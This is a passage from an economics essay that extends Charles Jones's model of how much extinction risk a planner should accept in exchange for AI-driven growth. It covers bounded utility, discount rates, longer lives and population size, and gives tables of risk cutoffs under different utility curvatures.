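Nobody expects infinite consumption, so it is more useful to assume that consumption jumps to some enormous level and stays there. Utility is then constant, and welfare with AI is that utility divided by r.

| Consumption jumps to | Log utility | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 16% | 5.8% | 2.5% |
| 100 times | 34% | 7.0% | 2.6% |
| 10,000 times | 54% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
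| A million times | 65% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| A trillion times | 79% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Infinity | 100% | 7.1% | 2.6% |

The acceptable extinction risks in the tenfold row are lower than those for the earlier tenfold level jump (25% under log utility and 6.5% at γ = 2) because growth here stops after the jump.

For a planner with γ of 2 or 3, the point where the singularity model breaks down doesn't matter as long as consumption has risen more than about a hundredfold by then. For a log planner, raising the cap on consumption always increases the risk worth taking, so the physical limit on consumption is one of the most important numbers in the calculation. Sunlight reaching the Earth carries roughly 10,000 times the energy that humanity uses. If consumption could rise only in proportion to energy use, and people stayed on Earth, the cap would be near the 54% row. If people could also get a hundred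 times more value from each unit of energy, the cap would move to the 65% row, but economics offers little help in judging whether they could.

Once consumption is capped, the date it reaches the cap matters again. If consumption follows the steadily rising path and reaches a million times today's level in about year 30, the highest extinction risk worth accepting under log utility is 50% instead of 65%. Nearly all of the welfare gain still comes after year 30, when each person would spend $40 billion a year.

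## Why an upper limit on utility makes the three models agree

At γ = 2, a planner should accept a 3.7% risk of extinction for an immediate doubling of consumption and a 7.1% risk for infinite consumption. The second risk is less than twice the first mainly because, at this γ, people in a rich country already have most of the utility that consumption can ever give them, rather than because of how economies grow.

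### The most that extra consumption can add

The calibration sets today's utility at 6. The upper limit is 7 at γ = 2 and 6.5 at γ = 3, so people already have 86% and 92% of the maximum, respectively. At γ = 2, unlimited wealth would add one unit of utility to each year, while extinction would take away six.

If consumption never grew without AI, the planner at γ = 2 would compare a certain utility of 6 with a 1 − δ chance of 7, and would accept an extinction risk of up to 1/7, or 14%. At γ = 3 the highest acceptable risk would be 7.7%. But even without AI, ordinary growth would close half of the gap between current utility and its upper limit at γ = 2, and two thirds of it at γ = 3, so the singularity cutoffs are only 7.1% and 2.6%.

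The same reasoning works for any utility function with an upper limit ū.

1. Utility with AI never exceeds ū, so W_A is at most ū/r.
2. Let G be the average gap between ū and the utility people would have without AI, with later years discounted at r. Then W₀ = (ū − G)/r.
3. Putting both into δ* = 1 − W₀/W_A gives δ* ≤ G/ū.
4. If consumption without AI never falls below today's level, G is at most ū − u(1), and so δ* ≤ 1 − u(1)/ū.

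The last expression is the share of maximum utility that people lack today. These steps require that AI affects welfare only through consumption and that the upper limit on utility is the same with AI as without it. They don't require CRRA utility or a particular path of growth.

A limit on utility keeps the cutoff low only if the limit is close to today's utility. The next table compares five utility functions, all calibrated to v = 6. In the exponential function, each extra unit of consumption closes 86% of the remaining gap between utility and its limit. Another function follows log utility until consumption reaches 100 times today's level, then stays flat.

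| Utility function | Upper limit | Share reached today | Cutoff for 10% growth | Cutoff for an immediate singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, 6.5 − 0.5e^(−2(c−1)) | 6.5 | 92% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| CRRA, γ = 3 | 6.5 | 92% | 1.9% | 2.6% |
| CRRA, γ = 2 | 7 | 86% | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| Log up to 100 times today's consumption, then flat | 10.6 | 57% | 22% | 34% |
| CRRA, γ = 1.01 | 106 | 6% | 35% | 93% |

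All five functions are bounded, but the models agree only in the top three rows. The exponential function and the CRRA function with γ = 2 both have a curvature of exactly 2 at today's consumption, yet the exponential function's cutoffs are about a third as high. So even a perfect measurement of γ among today's Americans would not determine where utility's upper limit is.

### The three models side by side

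The table sets out the cutoffs from the three models at the standard values, with Acemoglu's small gain included for comparison.

| Benefit from AI | Log utility | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level jump of 1.25% | 0.18% | 0.095% | 0.065% |
| Level jump: consumption doubles | 9.0% | 3.7% | 1.9% |
| Level jump: consumption rises tenfold | 25% | 6.5% | 2.5% |
| Growth acceleration: 10% a year forever | 36% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
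| Immediate singularity | 100% | 7.1% | 2.6% |

The cutoff for a singularity is 11 times the cutoff for a doubling under log utility, about twice as high at γ = 2 and a third higher at γ = 3. The order of the models also changes. A log planner prefers permanent 10% growth to a tenfold jump, because growth overtakes the jump after 29 years and the gap keeps widening. At γ = 2 the planner prefers the jump, because there is almost no utility left to gain by the time growth overtakes it.

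The agreement does not extend to small benefits. At γ = 2, Acemoglu's estimated gain justifies accepting about one seventy-fifth as much risk as a singularity does. An upper limit on utility reduces the value of enormous gains but does not raise the value of small ones. A cautious planner still has to ask whether AI will roughly double incomes or barely change them, and how soon. Past a doubling, economists' disagreements about growth matter much less.

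The same pattern appears when the risk is spread over many years, rather than falling on a single day as Jones assumes. *The Economics of p(doom)* includes a model in which the yearly chance of extinction rises with consumption towards a maximum, and Growiec and Prettner examine how high a maximum the planner should tolerate. For γ above 1, they find that the planner tolerates very little risk however fast AI makes the economy grow. For γ of 1 or below, the planner tolerates much more risk, and the amount depends more on the growth rate.

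### One-time jumps that are worth as much as faster growth

The earlier comparison between permanent 10% growth and an equally good one-time jump works for any growth rate. For γ above 1, a jump by a factor λ divides the shortfall from maximum welfare by λ^(γ−1). Setting the result equal to the shortfall under faster growth gives

λ^(γ−1) = (r + (γ−1)g_A)/(r + (γ−1)g₀).

At γ = 2, 10% growth gives λ = 0.12/0.04 = 3. Log utility has no maximum, and the condition becomes log λ = (g_A − g₀)/r. For 10% growth, log λ = 0.08/0.02 = 4, so λ is about 55.

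| Permanent growth with AI | Equal jump, log utility | Equal jump, γ = 2 | Equal jump, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5-fold | 1.8-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 10% | 55-fold | 3-fold | 1.9-fold |
| 30% | 1.2 million-fold | 8-fold | 3.2-fold |

For a planner with γ = 2, permanent 30% growth is worth the same as an eightfold rise in income today, while a singularity that builds up steadily and arrives in year 30 is worth only a doubling.

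The 55 in this table and the 55-fold rise in consumption in Jones's simpler model are both e⁴, but they come from different calculations. In the simpler model, people keep using a dangerous AI until the value of a year of life rises from 6 to 10 years of consumption. Under log utility, this requires log c to rise by 4. If the discount rate r were 4% instead of 2%, the simpler model would still give 55, but the jump equivalent to 10% growth would be only 7.4-fold.

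### How the value of a year of life changes the cutoff

Today's utility is 1/(γ−1) below the limit, whatever v is. The value of a year of life therefore affects how much people could lose but not how much they could gain. At γ = 2, the cutoff for an immediate singularity is 1/(2 × (1 + v)).

| Model and utility function | v = 3 | v = 6 | v = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling of consumption, γ = 2 | 6.7% | 3.7% | 2.3% |
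| 10% growth, γ = 2 | 8.7% | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| Immediate singularity, γ = 2 | 12.5% | 7.1% | 4.5% |
| Immediate singularity, γ = 3 | 4.8% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| 10% growth, log utility | 50% | 36% | 27% |

Infinite consumption would justify Hinton's 10% risk at γ = 2 only if v were 4 or less. With consumption of $40,000, a year of life would then be worth at most $160,000, and a statistical life at most about $6.4 million by Jones's method. But the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $13.7 million in 2024, which gives a v of about 8.6 and lowers the cutoff to 5.2%.

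The value of v matters less than γ. Halving v from 6 to 3 raises the singularity cutoff from 7.1% to 12.5%, while lowering γ from 2 to 1.1 raises it to 57%.

### Gambles that require a limit

The best-known argument for an upper limit on utility comes from a coin game, an early form of which Nicolaus Bernoulli devised in 1713. In the modern version, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if that takes one toss, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three and so on. The chance of each prize halves as the prize doubles, so every possible result adds $1 to the expected winnings, which are therefore infinite. Yet hardly anyone would pay much to play. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The St. Petersburg Paradox* describes two solutions. In 1728, Gabriel Cramér proposed that twenty million coins are worth no more to a sensible person than ten million, which puts a limit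 on utility. In 1738, Daniel Bernoulli proposed log utility, which gives the game a modest value.

Log utility solves only this version of the game. Karl Menger showed in 1934 that expected utility becomes infinite again if the prizes grow fast enough. Suppose AI multiplied consumption by e² (about 7) if the first toss landed heads, by e⁴ (about 55) if heads first came on the second toss, by e⁸ (about 3,000) on the third, by e¹⁶ (about 9 million) on the fourth, and so on. Each prize is finite, but a planner with log utility would have infinite expected utility, and so would accept any risk short of certain extinction for a chance to play. At γ = 2, the cutoff for acceptable extinction risk stays below 7.1% no matter how fast the prizes grow.

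Kenneth Arrow concluded in 1970 that a rational person's utility must have a limit. Continuity, one of the usual axioms of expected utility theory, supports his conclusion. Under this axiom, if someone prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C must be exactly as good as B. Let A be a singularity, B life without AI, and C extinction. No such gamble exists for a log planner, because even the smallest chance of the singularity beats life without AI.

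The philosopher Richard Jeffrey dismissed the coin game because no bank could cover its prizes. Applied to AI, his argument is that energy and materials limit consumption, so utility never reaches infinity and the paradox never arises. Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson reply that any nonzero chance that the bank could pay makes the expected utility infinite again.

Even if Arrow is right that utility has an upper limit, his argument gives no reason to put that limit near today's utility. If log utility went flat once consumption reached a trillion times today's level, that would solve the coin game, but a jump to that level would still justify a 79% risk of extinction. Jones's objection to the 100% cutoff gives no reason either, because a planner with γ = 1.01 has bounded utility and a cutoff of 93%, which is hardly more appealing. The case for a limit of 7 or 6.5 rests on estimates of γ from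 people whose consumption was close to today's.

### Extending the curve beyond the evidence

American income per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870, and Jones notes that Americans have living standards about 50 times higher than people in the least developed countries. Growth of 10% a year for 70 years would raise income a thousandfold, and no study of working hours, saving or investment covers a rise that large.

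A small change in the utility curve above those levels can greatly alter the cutoff. Suppose utility follows γ = 2 until consumption reaches ten times today's level, then becomes logarithmic, with each further doubling adding 0.07. The cutoff for permanent 10% growth then rises from 4.9% to 8.3%. An immediate jump to a million times today's consumption, with no growth afterwards, would justify a 19% risk instead of about 7%, and infinite consumption would justify any risk. The two curves are identical below ten times today's consumption, so people at ordinary American incomes would behave the same under either.

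The behaviour of the very rich offers some evidence against this alternative. According to Faster, Please!'s *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI*, the economists Philip Trammell and Charles Jones write that people like Bill Gates and Jeff Bezos presumably gain nothing from additional spending. If so, utility flattens at least as fast as γ = 2 implies, although the claim about billionaires is an assumption rather than a measurement.

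Life satisfaction surveys offer evidence for log utility, because average ratings tend to rise by similar amounts with each doubling of income. At γ = 2, a doubling from $2,000 to $4,000 a year should add 20 times as much utility as a doubling from $40,000 to $80,000. But the surveys cover only current incomes, and a rating scale that stops at 10 cannot show whether utility keeps rising forever. Ratings also need not measure what people weigh when they risk their lives. The surveys are therefore evidence against γ = 2 at low incomes, but they provide little evidence about utility at a thousand times today's incomes.

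Trammell's *Utility Growth and the VSL* explains a deeper problem with using financial choices as evidence about utility. Choices between risky and safe investments show how curved utility is at one date, and saving shows how the value of an extra dollar changes between dates. Neither shows whether life as a whole is getting better. Suppose that every decade some improvement made each year of life one unit better, for rich and poor alike. The value of an extra dollar would not change, so people would save and invest exactly as before. An economist could detect the improvement only from choices that put lives at risk.

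### New goods that raise the limit

The proof that AI can add only the missing share of utility assumed that AI does not change the limit. In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell imagines a society whose only consumption good is horses. Its economists would find that utility levels off as people acquire more horses and conclude that it has an upper limit. But a middle-class American today seems better off than someone with endless horses and nothing else. The limit they found applied only to horses, and later inventions raised it.

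In Trammell's model, people spread their consumption c evenly over a range of goods of size L, and the utility from each good has a limit. Total utility is L times the utility from consuming c/L of each good. With the γ = 2 calibration and today's range set to 1, this is

U = L × (7 − L/c).

Consuming more of a fixed range of goods moves people towards 7L, while a wider range raises 7L itself. Only goods that differ from existing ones widen the range, since a loaf twice the usual size gives people nothing that two ordinary loaves would not.

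If AI caused a one-time 10% increase in both consumption and the range of goods, utility would be 10% higher in every future year, and the cutoff would be 1 − 1/1.1, or 9.1%. That is more than the 7.1% cutoff for infinite consumption of existing goods. The 9.1% calculation assumes that all the value of being alive comes from goods. If half of today's utility came from things like friendship that new products leave unchanged, the cutoff would be 5.1%.

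New goods would also appear without AI, so what matters is whether AI makes them appear faster. Trammell shows how to infer the rate at which they appear from interest rates. In his model, the interest rate equals people's impatience plus γ times the growth of consumption per good. If the interest rate is one percentage point above impatience, γ is 2 and total consumption grows by 2% a year, then consumption per good grows by 0.5% a year and the range of goods by 1.5%. The next table uses these growth rates for the path without AI and keeps the other standard values.

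| Path with AI | Cutoff at γ = 2 |
|---|---|
| 10% consumption growth, range still grows by 1.5% | 6.4% |
| Infinite consumption at once, range still grows by 1.5% | 7.1% |
| 10% consumption growth, range grows by 1.6% | 25% |
| 10% consumption growth, range grows by 1.75% | 53% |
| 10% consumption growth, range grows by 2% or more | 100% |

If AI doesn't change the pace of invention, the cutoffs are about the same as before. If AI speeds it up by a tenth of a percentage point, the cutoff is about four times as high. The effect is so large because a limit on utility that rises by 1.5% a year already cancels most of the 2% discount rate. If the limit rises by 2% or more a year, welfare becomes infinite and the planner has the same problem as under log utility.

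Economists cannot tell from a growth forecast how fast the upper limit on utility will rise. *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026) describes an economy in which food production grows by 5% a year until someone invents the string quartet, whose output grows by only 1%. People shift their spending towards music, and measured growth falls towards 1%, although they have as much food as before and music as well. In another example, every good eventually becomes free and unlimited, as digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* already are, and by then people spend their money on newer goods that are still scarce. Each good goes through its own singularity, yet measured growth is constant and utility rises by the same amount every year. An economist choosing among the level jump, growth acceleration and singularity would classify that economy as steady growth and, at γ = 2,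 would wrongly conclude that its yearly gains in utility must shrink towards zero.

Measuring how fast the limit has risen requires evidence from choices about survival. *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) starts from the value of a statistical life, which equals the utility of the rest of a person's life divided by the utility of an extra dollar. The growth rate of lifetime utility is therefore the growth rate of the value of a statistical life plus that of the utility of an extra dollar, which is estimated from interest rates. Between 1940 and 2024, the American value of a statistical life rose by 6.0% a year without adjusting for inflation, and the utility of an extra dollar fell by 3.7% a year. Lifetime utility therefore grew by 2.3% a year, making it about seven times as high as in 1940. Another series for the value of life gives a fivefold rise. The usual method, which applies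 a fixed utility curve to consumption growth, gives only a doubling.

The estimate depends heavily on the interest rate. If the right rate were four percentage points above the rate on short-term government debt, lifetime utility would have fallen by more than half since 1940. The baseline figures in Trammell and Jones's slides also show an odd pattern, with lifetime utility rising by 10.1% a year in the 1940s and falling by 0.5% a year between 1980 and 2024, when personal computers, the internet and smartphones arrived. Part of that pattern may come from joining two sources, one that ends in 1980 and a government figure for 2024. In his post on the method, Trammell lists other explanations for the rise, including that people came to fear death more because fewer believe in heaven. He treats the result as slight evidence for each.

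The model also appeals to economists because new goods help to explain why people demand such high returns for holding shares and yet save so much, according to the abstract of a 2023 paper by Trammell quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023). Within any one year, the value of an extra dollar falls quickly as people spend more, which makes them cautious, but extra dollars keep their value across years because there will be new things to buy. This explanation requires people to be more averse to risk than to uneven spending over time, which fits the estimates from finance but not the corrected ones from economics.

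The most persuasive examples of goods that no money could once buy are medical. Nathan Rothschild, the richest man in the world in the 1830s, died at 58 of an infection that, according to Faster, Please!'s account of the paper, $10 of antibiotics would probably cure today. But he lost years of life, which the calculation counts separately from consumption. It is harder to judge how much smartphones or recorded music raised the value of a year for someone who already had plenty. Still, an AI that could do all research would probably invent new kinds of goods, and a planner who relies on a fixed limit assumes that none of them will matter much. That assumption is a better reason to doubt the 7.1% than the surveys or the long extrapolation of γ.

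### What a limit commits the planner to

Bounded utility has uncomfortable results of its own. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. A devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years and has a 99.9% chance of working. He keeps offering similar trades, each for ten times as many years and a slightly lower chance of working. Every trade looks worthwhile, but after 50,000 of them the ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person dies that night.

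Someone who refuses one of the trades turns down a vastly larger prize to avoid a tiny increase in risk, which Beckstead and Thomas call timidity. Someone who takes them all gives up a sure thing for a tiny chance of something enormous, which they call recklessness. The only way to avoid both is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. A planner who maximises expected value is timid if value has an upper limit and reckless if it doesn't. The log planner who accepts any risk for a singularity is reckless, and the planner with γ = 2 is timid.

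Timidity becomes extreme once people are rich. At γ = 2, a society with a thousand times today's consumption and no other prospect of growth has a utility of 6.999 out of a maximum of 7, so it should refuse to become a million times richer if the risk of extinction were more than one in 7,000. Under log utility, the same society should accept a risk of up to 52%. Neither answer seems right, though refusing looks less strange given how hard it is to name something the extra wealth would buy.

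Beckstead and Thomas also argue that timid theories make decisions depend on remote events that nobody can influence. If the total value of everything that ever happens had a limit, the value of saving a life here would depend on how much happy people in distant galaxies had already contributed toward that limit. This objection does not apply to Jones's planner, who limits what one person can get from consumption in a year but adds up people and years without limit. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that extra years of happy life become less valuable as they accumulate, and a planner can agree with them about this while still thinking that a fifteenth house adds almost nothing. Such a planner is timid about wealth but reckless about the number of good lives, because a large enough increase in that number would justify almost any risk.

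## The weight on the future, longer lives and larger populations

Jones's planner counts future lives through the effective discount rate, r = ρ − b + m, which falls if people become more patient, live longer or have more children. If r falls equally with and without AI, the cutoff at γ = 2 goes down. If AI lowers r by helping people live longer or have more children, the cutoff can rise from 5% to more than 90%.

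### How discounting acts on each model

The next table applies the earlier formulas at other discount rates, using the same rate with and without AI.

| Discount rate r | Doubling, log utility | 10% growth, log utility | Doubling, γ = 2 | 10% growth, γ = 2 | Immediate singularity, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 9.6% | 24% | 5.0% | 5.7% | 9.5% |
| 2% (standard) | 9.0% | 36% | 3.7% | 4.9% | 7.1% |
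| 1% | 8.0% | 50% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| 0.5% | 6.5% | 62% | 1.4% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| 0.1% | 2.6% | 75% | 0.34% | 0.54% | 0.68% |
| Limit as r approaches 0 | 0% | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A more patient planner has a higher cutoff in only one column. A patient planner puts most weight on the distant future, so the cutoff depends on how much AI improves life in those years, as a share of what life would be worth then.

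Under log utility, utility in year t is 6 + 0.10t with 10% growth and 6 + 0.02t without AI, which gives 11 against 7 in year 50 and 56 against 16 in year 500. The ratio approaches five to one over time, so W₀/W_A approaches one fifth and the cutoff approaches 80%. A doubling of consumption adds the same 0.69 to utility in every year. This is 10% of utility without AI in year 50 but only 4% in year 500, because ordinary growth has made people richer by then.

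At γ = 2, people would eventually come close to the highest possible utility even without AI. The gap from that maximum is 1 unit today, 0.37 after 50 years of ordinary growth and 0.007 after 250 years. An immediate singularity would close the gap, but even without discounting, the gain summed over all future time is only 50 units, or about eight years of life at today's level. Extinction would eliminate all future years of life, which have a discounted value of 1,360 units at r = 0.5%. As r approaches zero, the value of the future grows without limit while the gain from AI never exceeds 50 units, so the cutoff falls to zero. Jones compares this result to the argument in William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, which gives great weight to future generations.

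Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient population would accept a higher risk of immediate extinction. Their figures support this only for γ of 1 or below. At γ = 1.5 and 30% growth, lowering the discount rate from 3% to 0.2% reduces the risk their planner tolerates from 0.28% to 0.08%.

Other dangers to humanity can also raise the discount rate. A yearly extinction risk of 1% from war or disease would raise r from 2% to 3%, because people may not be alive to enjoy later years. The cutoff for 10% growth would then rise from 4.9% to 5.5% at γ = 2 and fall from 36% to 29% under log utility. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner argue that people who come to believe in a higher risk of extinction grow more impatient, and so have less reason to spend money on preventing it. The only exception is a measure that people expect to work, since it would lower both the risk and the impatience.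 The AI calculation has a mild version of this problem at γ = 2, because a planner who believes other extinction risks are higher would accept a slightly higher risk from AI.

### When welfare has no finite total

For γ below 1, welfare is finite only if r is greater than (1 − γ)g. Otherwise later years count at least as much as earlier ones.

At γ = 0.7, welfare with 2% growth is infinite if r is 0.6% or less, and welfare with AI's 10% growth is infinite if r is 3% or less. When r is the standard 2%, welfare is infinite only with AI, and the cutoff for extinction risk is 100%. When r is 0.5%, welfare is infinite with or without AI, so the cutoff formula becomes infinity divided by infinity, which is undefined.

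*The Economics of p(doom)* contains a table of tolerated risks that shows both cases. At γ = 0.7, it covers four discount rates, from 0.2% to 5%, and five growth rates, from 5% to 40%. Three of the 20 entries are numbers. Five, all at a discount rate of 0.2%, are "not defined" because welfare is infinite with and without AI. The other twelve are "TAI", for transformative AI, meaning that the planner should build it at any risk short of certain extinction. These twelve entries are not strong evidence in AI's favour, because they result from a discount rate that is too low for the assumed growth. At a 3% discount rate, the tolerated risk is 40% with 5% growth, but the entry for 10% growth is "TAI" because 0.3 × 10% is exactly 3%.

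Growiec and Prettner also ask how late extinction would have to come for AI to be worth developing if extinction were certain to follow. At the 0.2% discount rate, the entries for γ = 0.7 are "no TAI", because welfare without AI is infinite and welfare in a world that ends is finite, even if it ends after a million years.

Where an entry is undefined, ending the sum at a finite date gives a cutoff, but that cutoff depends on the date, and the model provides no basis for choosing one. With γ = 0.7, r = 0.5% and 10% growth, a planner who counted only the next 100 years would have a cutoff of 67%, while one who counted 300 years would have a cutoff of 99%.

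With γ above 1, utility has an upper limit, so welfare becomes infinite only if r falls to zero or below. That can happen when the population grows as fast as the planner discounts the future.

### Longer lives

An AI that could raise economic growth to 10% a year would probably also improve medicine. Jones assumes that it halves the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, which lowers r from 2% to 1.5% on the path with AI. At γ = 2, the upper limit on welfare rises from 7/0.02 = 350 to 7/0.015 = 467. With 10% growth, welfare is 1/0.115 = 8.7 below that limit, or 458. Welfare without AI is still 325, so the cutoff is 1 − 325/458, or 29%.

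The table separates the effect of medicine from the effect of growth. The first row is calculated from the same formula, and the other rows match Jones's published results at γ = 2 and γ = 3.

| What AI changes | Log utility | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death rate halved, growth stays at 2% | 28% | 26% | 25% |
| 10% growth, death rate unchanged | 36% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth and death rate halved | 59% | 29% | 27% |
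| Immediate singularity and death rate halved | 100% | 30% | 27% |

Halving the death rate justifies an extinction risk of about 25%, whatever the curvature of the utility function. It lowers the discount rate from 2% to 1.5%, which raises the value of an endless future by a third, and a 25% risk of losing that future would offset the gain. Jones told SIEPR that this was the surprise in his results.

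He explains it by saying that longer lives and extinction are "in the same units". Extra consumption has diminishing returns, and at γ = 2 it can add at most one unit of utility to a year of life. An extra year of life adds six or seven units, the same amount that extinction takes away for each year lost. If the danger came every year instead of once, a person's chance of living another T years would be e^(−(δ+m)T), where δ is the yearly risk of extinction and m the ordinary death rate. Only the sum of δ and m matters, so an AI that raised δ by 0.4 percentage points and lowered m by 0.5 would lengthen lives on average.

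The size of the gain depends on Jones's unusual assumption that people have the same chance of dying at every age, which means that halving that chance doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. In real populations, an adult's yearly risk of death doubles about every eight years. Halving the risk at every age would therefore give people the risk of someone eight years younger and add about eight years to life. If life expectancy rose from 100 to 108 years, the cutoff at γ = 2 with 10% growth would be 8.5% instead of 29%. AI would have to slow ageing to justify a risk of 29%.

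Medicine would also improve without AI. If the death rate would have halved anyway in 50 years, the cutoff falls from 29% to 20%. If instead AI's medical advances take 20 years to arrive while growth speeds up at once, it falls to 23%. A 20-year delay in faster growth more than halved the cutoff, but delaying medical advances lowers it less because a longer life is worth at least as much to a rich person as to a poor one.

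AI might also protect people from other causes of extinction, such as asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war. If those risks totaled 0.1% a year and AI halved them, r would fall by 0.05 percentage points and the cutoff for 10% growth would rise from 4.9% to 7.3%. The benefit is negligible if only natural disasters count, because Growiec and Prettner, citing Ord, estimate that humanity's expected lifespan under natural risks alone is at least a few hundred thousand years. They also point out that AI could make other risks worse, for example by designing pathogens.

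### Why patience can push the cutoff above 90%

When AI lengthens lives, a lower discount rate can make the planner accept far more risk. Jones sets impatience minus the birth rate at −0.45%. Adding the death rate, which AI halves, gives an effective discount rate of 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it. If the death rate did not change, an immediate singularity would justify an extinction risk of 3.1% at γ = 2 and 0.9% at γ = 3. If it halves, the cutoff is 91% at both values of γ.

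Almost all of the acceptable risk comes from dividing by a number close to zero. An endless future is worth 1/0.0055, or 182, times one year's utility without AI, and 1/0.0005, or 2,000, times with it. That elevenfold gain justifies an extinction risk of up to 10/11, or 91%, before counting any gain in consumption.

Longer lives alone can't have that effect, since lifespans only double. The rest comes from population growth. Jones holds the birth rate fixed as a share of the population, so when fewer people die each year, the population grows half a percentage point faster forever. A patient planner counts all those extra people. Jones acknowledges the problem and tests it with an example in which the same number of people are born every year, each lives for a fixed time, and the planner does not discount. Doubling the length of life then doubles the population once, and the planner should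 accept a risk of up to 50%. Jones concludes that the fixed birth rate is "not important".

His example shows that a planner with a very long view would still accept a large risk, but it doesn't support a figure above 90%. If births equal deaths today and the number of births stays fixed, the population is constant without AI, while with AI it rises gradually to twice its present size and stays there. Under these assumptions, at Jones's own discount rates, his 91% at γ = 2 becomes 34%, and his 29% for 10% growth at the standard rate becomes 21%.

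Houlden's summary of Jones's paper reaches a similar result by valuing each generation's lifetimes. If people discount their own later years at 1% and face a 1% chance of death each year, a lifetime is worth 1/0.02 = 50 years of present life. If AI halves the chance of death, a lifetime is worth 1/0.015, or about 67 years. The highest extinction risk worth accepting for that gain is 1 − 50/67, or about 25%. This cutoff doesn't depend on how much the planner cares about future generations, because every generation gains by the same proportion.

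Counting only people already alive leads to higher figures again, although it gives future generations no weight. Bostrom (2026) takes this view in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive will die without it. According to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*, his simplest model assumes that success would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, raising life expectancy to about 1,400 years. People would then live longer on average than without superintelligence, even if the extinction risk were 97%.

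A 3% chance of living 1,400 years averages out to 42 years, slightly more than the 40 that Jones assumes a typical adult has left. If people discounted their own later years at 1%, the same comparison would justify a risk of about 69% instead of 97%. A higher average is also a poor guide to what people would choose, because at a 97% risk nearly everyone would lose their remaining years. Bostrom's fuller models add safety progress, discounting and diminishing value from extra years, and he still finds that high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting.

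### Larger populations

AI could raise the birth rate as well as lower the death rate, by making families richer or by creating new kinds of minds whose welfare counts. Houlden adds this to Jones's simpler model, in which the planner chooses how many years to run a dangerous AI. If the population grows at a rate n while the AI runs, the planner should continue until a year of life is worth g/(δ − n) years of consumption. Population growth is subtracted from δ, the yearly risk of extinction. With g at 10%, δ at 1%, γ = 2 and no population growth, the planner runs the AI for 4.5 years and accepts a 4% chance of extinction. If the population grows by 0.5% a year, the planner runs it for 11 years and accepts a 10% chance. If n is as high as δ, the planner never switches the AI off.

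The blog post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024) considers the yes-or-no choice and compares several ways of valuing population size. It assumes that AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year and finds the following acceptable risks.

| How the planner values people | Acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| Jones's model, with longer lives | 30% |
| Welfare proportional to the number of people | 52% |
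| Value rises with the logarithm of population | 36% |
| Value of numbers follows a CRRA curve with an upper limit | 8% |

If impatience is 3%, the effective discount rate falls from 2% to 1%, which doubles the value of an endless future. That alone justifies a 50% risk, and infinite consumption raises it to 52%. The risk worth taking rises in a straight line with the population growth rate, and harsimony objects that it passes 100% when growth is high enough. The objection is right about the formula, but this happens because welfare with AI becomes infinite once population growth reaches the rate of impatience, and the formula no longer applies.

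A society that faced several such choices would almost certainly destroy itself, since taking a 52% risk five times leaves a 2.5% chance of survival. Harsimony therefore tries the logarithm, the basis of the Kelly criterion, which gamblers use to size their bets so that they never lose everything. The CRRA curve implies even more caution.

Both of these have a flaw that makes their figures hard to use. harsimony sets the starting population to 1, reasoning that shifting or rescaling utility changes nothing, but shifting does change the cutoff when extinction is fixed at zero. At γ = 2, with impatience of 3% and an immediate singularity, the logarithmic rule gives a cutoff of 53% if today's population counts as 1 and 10% if it counts as eight billion. The same flaw explains the 8% in the last row. harsimony reports that with today's actual population, the acceptable risk is 8% whatever AI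 does to population growth, because the value of a larger population is already so close to its limit. That leaves roughly the benefit of infinite consumption, which is 8.6% by Jones's formula at a 3% discount rate.

Growiec and Prettner avoid this problem in *The Economics of p(doom)* by multiplying each year's utility by the population raised to a power ν between 0 and 1. The size of the starting population then cancels, and the discount rate becomes ρ − νn. They apply this weighting only where AI leaves population growth unchanged, but it extends easily to harsimony's case. The cutoff for an immediate singularity at γ = 2 is 54% if ν is 1, 26% if it is 0.5 and 8.6% if it is 0.

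Choosing ν is an ethical question on which economics gives little guidance. At ν = 1 the planner cares about total welfare, and would prefer an enormous population with lives barely worth living to a smaller, happier one, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. At ν = 0 the planner cares only about average welfare, and sees no loss if the population shrinks to almost nothing, as long as the survivors live well.

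### Extinction and the same number of separate deaths

Jones's planner rates a 10% chance of extinction no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, because his model fixes the birth rate. A population that lost a tenth of its people would stay a tenth smaller forever, so expected welfare falls by 10% either way.

Real populations can recover from such a loss. Suppose the survivors had more children and closed half of the gap every 35 years. With constant utility, the deaths would then reduce welfare by 5% at r = 2% and by 2% at r = 0.5%. A patient planner, with r = 0.5%, should therefore regard the certain death of a tenth of humanity as equivalent to a 2% chance of extinction, and should want much stronger protection against extinction than against ordinary deaths.

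Parfit made the best-known version of this argument by comparing a catastrophe that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone. If only the present generation counts, most of the loss comes from the deaths of the first 99%. If all generations count equally, he held, the deaths of the last 1% are the greater loss, because they end all future lives. This conclusion depends on the survivors rebuilding the population. With a fixed birth rate, every future generation would be only 1% of the size it would otherwise have been, so the last 1% would account for only 1% of the total loss. Alexandrie and Eden, in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective*, answer the question in their title with "not in standard population models".

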